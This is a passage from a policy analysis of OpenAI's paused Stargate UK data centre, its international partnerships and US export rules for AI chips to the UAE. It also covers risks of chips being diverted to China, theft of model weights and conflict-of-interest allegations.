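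OpenAI paused the project on 9 April 2026. It had not gone ahead with the chip lease, as Verdict reported, so it had no contract to cancel. A spokesperson said OpenAI was still delivering on its memorandum with the government to bring AI into public services, according to Capacity.

Reporting by the Guardian in July suggests that the plan for Cobalt Park was poorly developed from the start. OpenAI had apparently never visited the site before the announcement (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*). The Chinese technology site IT之家 gave more of the Guardian's evidence in *英国“星际之门”项目被曝为“空头支票”，OpenAI从未实地考察核心选址* (2026). People familiar with the preparations said the government had approached OpenAI and Nscale in a hurry before Trump's visit because it wanted something big to announce. Official records released to the Guardian showed no meeting between either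 company and the local authorities in North Tyneside. Nvidia did not meet the regional authority until February 2026, five months after Trump's visit.

The sources were anonymous, and some may have wanted to shift the blame for a failed project. Nscale said its chief commercial officer had been to North Tyneside, but didn't say whether the officer had met local officials. OpenAI repeated its April statement when asked about a visit. The lack of planning applications is better evidence than any of this, because nobody could have built a new data centre without them.

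### Why OpenAI paused the British project

OpenAI said it would go ahead with Stargate UK when conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" made long-term investment possible. However, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) reported that the pause came as OpenAI was reining in its spending plans before a stock market listing.

The price of electricity is a plausible reason, since British businesses pay some of the highest rates in Europe. But they already did in September 2025, when OpenAI announced the project, and OpenAI did not say what had changed. OpenAI also did not sign a contract in Narvik, Norway, where electricity is cheap and the developer was the same.

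The point about regulation is harder to assess because, as TechRadar's *OpenAI halts £31 billion Stargate UK project over rising energy costs* noted, OpenAI gave no specifics. TechRadar and The Next Web (2026) suggested that copyright was the issue. The British government had favoured letting AI developers train models on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out, but it retreated after protests from musicians such as Elton John and Dua Lipa. That dispute is about training, while the partners had presented Stargate UK as a way to deploy OpenAI's technology in Britain. Running a finished model in Tyneside raises few of the same copyright questions. OpenAI may have wanted to pressure ministers, or it may have had other rules in mind.

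The spending explanation fits more of what OpenAI did that spring. ITPro's *OpenAI hits the brakes on Stargate UK infrastructure project* reports that in March OpenAI and Oracle dropped a plan to expand their campus in Abilene, Texas, after negotiations stalled partly over financing. The British pause came in April, and news of the Norwegian deal that OpenAI never signed followed six days later. British energy prices can't explain the decisions in Texas or Norway. Renting through Microsoft would also suit a company that still wanted compute but didn't want another long lease before a listing. OpenAI probably chose to cut in Britain partly because costs there were high, but it seems to have needed to cut spending already.

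Later events partly support OpenAI's complaints about British power, though more on supply than on price. Nscale had planned a separate 50 MW data centre at Loughton in Essex, with about 23,000 GPUs for Microsoft from early 2027. Microsoft pulled out in October 2026. *Microsoft trekker seg ut av stor Nscale-avtale* (Røise, 2026), citing the Telegraph, reports that the site can't get grid power until the 2030s. Nscale said it was looking for other power sources. DCD's *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex* notes that Microsoft would have been the anchor tenant.

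OpenAI is still trying to build in Britain. On 8 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Amazon Leads Bids for Teesside Site* reported that OpenAI and Google had bid against Amazon, the favourite, for a 220-acre site on a former steelworks in north-east England. The site could have 1.4 GW of power in 2029, many times what Stargate UK would have needed. The bid is still far from a contract, but if OpenAI is willing to build there under the same laws, regulation was probably not the main obstacle in April.

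### Nscale after OpenAI

Nscale, which was OpenAI's developer in both countries, has secured large customer commitments without OpenAI's business. Rijo (2026), in *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*, reported from the company's September filing for a New York listing that these commitments totalled $103.4 billion at the end of August. Microsoft and Anthropic, OpenAI's main American rival, accounted for up to $88.4 billion of that. In the first half of 2026, however, Nscale had revenue of $140.6 million and lost $1.02 billion.

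Nscale also had no committed financing for the Anthropic contracts, which are worth up to $44.6 billion. A signed contract makes it easier to borrow but doesn't guarantee a loan, and as Loughton showed, a customer may leave if the power doesn't arrive. According to Røise, some investors wanted Nscale to roughly halve the valuation it was seeking. A government that relies on a developer like Nscale depends on that company's ability to raise money as well as on OpenAI's intentions.

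### Partnerships in other countries

In October 2025 OpenAI signed a letter of intent with Sur Energy for a data centre site of up to 500 MW in Argentina. That month it also signed a memorandum with South Korea's science ministry and agreed to explore data centres with the conglomerates SK and Samsung. In December it signed a memorandum with the Australian operator NextDC for a campus in Sydney.

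The Indian plan, from February 2026, was firmer. OpenAI was to become the first customer of the Tata group's new data centre business, starting with 100 MW. In Argentina, South Korea and Australia, OpenAI had agreed only to explore or plan a project at the time of each announcement.

The other agreements are for software, training or education. In Germany, the software company SAP planned to offer OpenAI's models to public bodies from 2026, on servers inside the country. Estonia was an early partner for ChatGPT in secondary schools, and OpenAI (2026) welcomed Singapore to its education programme in May 2026.

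Chile is the most recent partner. On 17 November 2026 it signed a memorandum on training civil servants and helping start-ups. *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the deal is non-binding and specifies no investment. OpenAI said it had the support of a US Commerce Department export programme.

For Argentina, South Korea, Australia, India and Germany, the table shows the status of each deal when OpenAI announced it. The deals may have progressed since then.

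| Country | Main subject | State |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Data centre | No OpenAI contract with Nscale; Microsoft has taken the capacity |
| United Kingdom | Data centre; public services | Data centre paused since April 2026; work on public services continuing at that time |
| Argentina | Data centre | Letter of intent, October 2025 |
| South Korea | Data centres | Memorandum and exploratory agreements, October 2025 |
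| Australia | Data centre | Memorandum, December 2025 |
| India | Data centre | OpenAI named as first customer, February 2026 |
| Germany | Software for public bodies | Launch planned for 2026 |
| Estonia | Education | Pilot in schools |
| Singapore | Education | Joined in May 2026 |
| Chile | Training and start-ups | Non-binding memorandum, November 2026 |

These agreements suggest a move towards software. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who heads OpenAI for Countries, argued in *How countries can end the capability overhang* (January 2026) that many countries were using far less of AI's potential than they could and risked falling behind for good. RTÉ's *OpenAI seeks to increase global AI use in everyday life* described Osborne still pitching data centres alongside software to officials at Davos that week. Unlike a data centre, a school programme needs no grid connection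 or billion-dollar loan, and OpenAI can start one within months.

Counting the UAE, the table gives eleven countries, so OpenAI has passed its goal of "pursuing" ten projects if a memorandum or a school programme counts as a project. OpenAI's Chris Lehane used a looser count when he said the programme had already worked with more than 50 countries, according to Newswav's *Former UK chancellor George Osborne joins OpenAI*.

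Only seven of the eleven countries had a data centre plan. OpenAI is no longer a prospective direct tenant in Norway, and the United Kingdom plan is on hold. OpenAI was a firm customer in perhaps two of the seven, the UAE and India. None of the seven appears to have a Stargate data centre in operation.

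## US chip exports to the Gulf: the licences and the arguments

US companies can generally ship AI chips to Norway and the United Kingdom without a licence, so export rules did not delay OpenAI's plans there. But chips bound for Abu Dhabi, in the UAE, needed approval from the US Commerce Department until July 2026, when the department dropped the requirement for G42, OpenAI and several other buyers. Most of the arguments about these exports were made before that change, and some now look weaker or stronger.

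### From the diffusion rule to licence-free access

The Biden administration first required a licence for AI chips going to the UAE and Saudi Arabia. In its last days, it drew up a wider system called the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. *UAE chip deal* (Combs, 2025) reported that the rule left first-tier countries such as Norway and the United Kingdom unaffected, limited purchases by a second tier that included the UAE, Saudi Arabia and India, and was strictest with China, Russia and Iran.

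The second-tier limits were fairly generous. A foreign company that met strict security standards could have bought the equivalent of 320,000 H100s by 2027, according to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. Each trusted US company could also have put up to 7% of its compute in any one second-tier country.

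The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect. Sales to the UAE still needed a licence, because the older licence requirement applied to countries on certain US watch lists, and the UAE was on the list for missile technology.

Sources told Reuters that month that the UAE might be able to import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, starting in 2025. G42 would reportedly get a fifth of them. But Reuters' *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* noted that statements from the White House and the Commerce Department did not mention greater access to chips.

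The approvals came later and were much smaller. In October 2025 the US Department of Commerce reportedly licensed chips for US companies in the UAE, such as Oracle. In November it let G42 and the Saudi state-backed company Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, on condition that they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Officials had reportedly first pressed the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges. By July 2026 G42 had received only a "first batch" of unstated size, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

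On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, which otherwise consists of NATO members and other close allies. It kept the licence requirement for AI chips but exempted the buyers listed in *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026).

| Recipient in the UAE | Treatment since 10 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed |
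| OpenAI, Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Apple, Meta, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence needed |
| G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 |
| MGX | Licence needed; the department intends to "favorably review" applications |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Licence needed unless the department adds them to the list |

G42 and Core42 have to become US companies by the April deadline or apply for approval again. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that US investors will own most of G42. Saudi Arabia got no such upgrade, so Humain still needs licences.

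The exemption for G42 seems to conflict with the U.S. Department of Commerce's 2025 promise to reserve the campus's compute for US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, also said in May 2025 that American companies would operate the data centres. G42 might count as an approved provider, since it sells cloud services through Core42, or it might put its own chips in other buildings. But the Emirati armed forces can now buy the chips too, and they are neither a hyperscaler nor a cloud provider. The promise may still hold for the campus, but it does not cover all the chips that the country can buy.

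### How many chips are at stake

Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, estimated that the 5 GW campus could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips. That is 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the power for cooling and other equipment, so the first 200 MW would support about 100,000 chips. Just Security estimated that 35,000 chips would fill a 100 MW data centre, or about 2.9 kilowatts each. At that rate, 200 MW would support about 70,000.

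Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy put one GB200, a chip of the same generation, at about 2.5 H100s. The table applies that ratio throughout.

| Quantity | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| G42's November 2025 licence | 35,000 | 87,500 |
| First 200 MW of Stargate UAE | 70,000–100,000 | 175,000–250,000 |
| G42's reported share of the allowance, per year | 100,000 | 250,000 |
| Diffusion rule's limit for one foreign company by 2027 | 128,000 | 320,000 |
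| Carnegie analysts' warning level, over two years | 160,000 | 400,000 |
| Whole reported allowance, per year | 500,000 | 1.25 million |
| Full 5 GW campus | 2.5 million | 6.25 million |

These figures are rough. Newer chips do more work, so later purchases would count for more than the table shows. Epoch AI estimates 253,000 H100-equivalents for the first 200 MW, which is close to the top of the range here.

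The chips licensed in November would fill between a third and a half of the first 200 MW. They were only about a quarter of what the Biden administration would have let a company with good security buy by 2027. The plan included more chips than the licences did. G42's reported share would have given it 250,000 H100-equivalents after one year and 500,000 after two, which is above the level at which Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought a Gulf company would be on track to build frontier-scale data centres.

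That level dates from May 2025, when the largest AI data centre in the world reportedly had about 200,000 H100s. It was meant to keep Gulf companies well behind the frontier, so it should rise as the frontier does. But the July rule sets no numerical limit for approved buyers, so G42's purchases now depend on money, electricity and how much Nvidia can deliver.

### Diversion to China

Critics in both US parties have worried most about diversion, in which chips, or access to them, reach someone who is not allowed to have them. In May 2025 the Republican-led House committee on China warned that Gulf deals without a new chip rule would give the Chinese Communist Party a way around export controls. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, also objected.

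Smuggling is the simplest form of diversion. In a letter defending the diffusion rule, Anthropic described smugglers who hid processors in prosthetic baby bumps or packed GPUs alongside live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these accounts as fanciful. Smuggling is probably a minor risk at a site like Stargate UAE, where the chips sit in heavy racks in a few known buildings and an inspector can count them.

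Remote access is harder to police. A Chinese company could rent computing time in Abu Dhabi without moving any chips, so an inspector would have to know who the customers are and what they are running. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy recommended barring Chinese customers from using the chips remotely to train advanced models or do military and intelligence work. They did not want to bar all Chinese use, because they saw some benefit in keeping Chinese customers dependent on foreign cloud services.

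G42's record is a further reason for concern about whether it would keep a Chinese partner away from a data centre. According to a Financial Times report relayed by Middle East Eye, US intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that G42 had provided technology to the Chinese company Huawei, including software for optimising missile flight, and that it had helped China extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. The sources were anonymous, and the report concerned software rather than American chips.

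The Emirati government answers critics by pointing to supervision. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025) describes a "Regulated Technology Environment" in which approved organisations submit to regular audits, third-party checks and oversight by both governments. The Commerce Department also keeps an export control officer in the UAE. After the July rule, Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the criticism inaccurate and argued that the UAE's new export status would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

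This answer is weaker now than it was in 2025 because, as Just Security pointed out, the limits on remote Chinese access were conditions of the export licences and lapse where no licence is needed. US law still forbids supplying certain users and uses, such as those connected with weapons programmes, but the department has given up reviewing each sale in advance. The Emirati system may impose similar limits. In an August 2026 letter, two House Democrats, Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, asked Lutnick for the text of any agreements with the UAE on diversion (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026). Meeks is the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, so if he had not seen the terms, it is unlikely that many people outside the two governments had.

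The UAE is also the only country in its new group that belongs to none of the multilateral regimes through which governments coordinate export controls, according to Freifeld's (2026) Reuters report, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*. Career staff at the Commerce Department reportedly warned that technology could reach China, but the White House overruled them.

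### Theft of model weights

A thief might want the models more than the chips. A model's weights are the numbers its developer obtains through training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. OpenAI has to keep a copy of the weights on machines in the UAE to answer requests there, and has presumably done so since it began offering local processing in August 2026.

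Besides approving everyone with access to its models, OpenAI promised in its May 2025 security paper to use hardware-backed security, cryptographic protection and a "zero-trust" design, in which the system checks every access request, even those from inside the network. It would also monitor and audit the people it approved, and tighten these measures as the models became more capable. Its risk review before each deployment follows its Preparedness Framework, its policy for assessing whether a model could cause severe harm.

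The review may be the most useful of these measures, because no one can steal a model in Abu Dhabi if OpenAI never sent it there. OpenAI launched local processing with only an older model, perhaps out of such caution or perhaps because of the usual delay in a new region.

OpenAI has less control over personnel than the paper implies. It can decide who logs in, but its landlord, G42, answers to the UAE's national security adviser. The paper, a general policy statement, does not cover a host government that wants physical access to the machines. Encryption would help in that case, though a state with its own engineers and unlimited time in the building is about the hardest opponent a security team could face. Just Security thought the July rule might make protection more difficult, since US officials now have less legal authority over these sites and see less of what happens there.

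### Frontier AI on foreign soil

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) argued in the *Foreign Policy* article *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* that the United States had freed itself from dependence on the region's oil and should not become dependent on it for AI. They wrote that if the largest training clusters were in the Gulf, American companies would need the goodwill of Gulf governments to develop their best models, and those governments might compete with the companies.

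The Trump administration replies that the UAE must also build data centres in the United States. The White House said in 2025 that the UAE had committed to US data centres "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) repeated that the UAE would make "matching investments" in US AI infrastructure. This is a firmer promise than the companies made when they announced Stargate UAE. If the UAE keeps it, each gigawatt in Abu Dhabi would be matched by another in the United States, and the Gulf could not overtake the United States through this deal. But neither government has published a list of the matching sites, and Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warned that Gulf investment pledges often include projects that were already under way.

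Building a frontier model takes skilled people as well as chips. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15% of the UAE's AI workforce was educated in the country, so most of the talent would have to come from abroad and could leave in a war.

The war has also weakened the business case. Before the war, connecting a 100 MW data centre in the UAE took about 22 months, slightly less than in the United States. Just Security assumed that the war would add a six-month delay, raise construction costs other than computing equipment by 10%, and require insurance at 0.5% of the capital cost each year. Even under these fairly mild assumptions, a data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States. The fear of losing frontier AI to the Gulf is less plausible now than it was in May 2025, and export policy had little to do with the change.

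### Legal control in a crisis

Lutnick gave an assurance that American companies would operate the data centres. This offers some protection if Washington and Abu Dhabi fall out, or if the UAE wants the chips for a purpose the United States opposes, because US courts and officials can give orders to those companies. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy preferred American subsidiaries or joint ventures for the same reason. They also thought a government would struggle to nationalise several companies' data centres and combine them into one cluster.

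If G42, the landlord, became a US company by the April 2027 deadline, it would come under American jurisdiction, but the buildings would still be in Abu Dhabi. A US court could fine G42 or order its American managers to switch off a service, but it could not stop Emirati soldiers from entering the site. Anyone who seized the machines would still need software, spare parts and skilled staff to keep them useful. That would limit what a seizure could achieve over several years, but might not limit it much over several weeks.

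Iran's attacks on Gulf data centres have since exposed a more immediate problem, which no ownership structure can solve.

### Whether China could supply the Gulf

David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said in March 2026 that the decision to let the UAE buy powerful chips had been a turning point in making American technology a dominant standard (Combs, 2026, *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'*). Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had argued in 2025 that the Biden rule would help China spread its AI abroad as it had spread its 5G networks. A Middle East Institute commentary also warned that if the United States turned away from the UAE and Saudi Arabia, China would quickly take its place.

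This argument holds only if China has enough competitive chips to spare. The smuggling that worries the other side suggests that China does not, because Chinese buyers would be unlikely to pay smugglers for Nvidia chips if their own industry made plenty of equivalents. Ben Buchanan, a former Biden official, reached the opposite conclusion to Sacks and Smith, arguing that the United States and its allies have such a large advantage in compute that they can be careful about where they send it.

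China could still supply part of the market. A ministry that wants a chatbot for permit applications doesn't need the best chips, and Beijing might sell at a loss to enter the market. The argument is stronger for ordinary government computing than for a 5 GW campus. It supports selling the Gulf some chips, which the diffusion rule would also have allowed, but does little to show that the United States had to drop the limits.

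### Whether Washington keeps its leverage

AI chips need replacing every three to five years. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy concluded that the US government could best enforce a deal by threatening to refuse future licences, since a data centre full of 2026 chips would be badly out of date by about 2030. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* made a more hopeful case that the deals would tie Gulf states to American technology and direct their capital towards American AI.

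The July rule has made that threat less precise. Officials could once hold back a shipment until G42 answered a question or the UAE paid what it had promised, and in 2025 they reportedly did so to get the UAE to pay. A former Commerce Department official told Reuters that the administration would no longer have room to debate such sales internally. The department would now have to change a published rule to cut off an approved buyer, which would amount to a diplomatic incident. G42 is the exception because its approval expires automatically in April 2027, giving US officials one more chance to ask for concessions.

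CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil, War in the Gulf* gives another reason to expect limited results from either side's pressure. Oil is extracted in particular places, while compute depends on chips, software, energy and data centres, and no country in this deal controls all four. The United States has the chips and software, and the UAE has cheap energy and a lot of money, some of which OpenAI wants.

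### Anthropic's position

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has opposed large data centres in the Gulf, but it has sought investment from the region. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended this position in a message to staff in July 2025. He argued that compute could give authoritarian governments military power or a hold over democracies, whereas a minority investor gets mainly a financial return. He admitted that the investment would still enrich people he would rather not enrich.

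The distinction holds for the physical risks, since an investor in Abu Dhabi cannot seize chips in Texas or copy model weights from a machine it doesn't have. It holds less well for influence, since Anthropic would face the same pressure as OpenAI not to offend Gulf investors.

Anthropic has since taken money from MGX, which also backs OpenAI, according to the CNBC story *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). OpenAI and xAI are on the July list of US companies that can receive chips in the UAE without a licence, but Anthropic is not. Anthropic's absence fits Amodei's policy, although it could still rent capacity from a listed company.

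### The Trump family's crypto business

The most serious allegation about the chip deal concerns the president's family. Days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs G42, bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that Trump's sons had co-founded. He reportedly paid $500 million, with about $187 million reportedly going to the Trump family. The Wall Street Journal revealed the purchase a year later. By then Trump had agreed the chip deal with the UAE, and MGX had used World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance.

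Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called the July rule corrupt. In a letter to Lutnick (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), she asked what analysis the department had done of the security risks and why it had put the UAE in a group whose other members all coordinate their export controls.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a denial that said Trump's assets are in a trust that his children manage and "there are no conflicts of interest." This answers only part of the charge, because the trust does not remove his family's interest in the company. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, testified to Congress that he had not discussed the UAE rules with World Liberty or the president's family. According to Kamlager-Dove and Meeks, Kessler did not answer when asked whether Lutnick had. CNBC found no evidence in the rule itself that the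 investment had influenced it, but such evidence would be unlikely to appear in a published regulation.

The administration had other reasons to favour the UAE. It publicly described the July upgrade as recognition of Emirati support in the war with Iran, and the UAE is a huge investor in the United States. The pace of the licences also counts somewhat against a simple exchange of money for chips, since G42 waited ten months after the purchase for an approval that covered about a third of what it had wanted for one year. But the secrecy of the stake and the reports that the White House overruled its own experts count in favour of one. The sequence of events justifies an investigation but does not prove there was a bargain. Democrats won the November 2026 midterm elections, so from January, three months before G42's approval expires, they will be able to call Lutnick to testify and demand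 the department's records.
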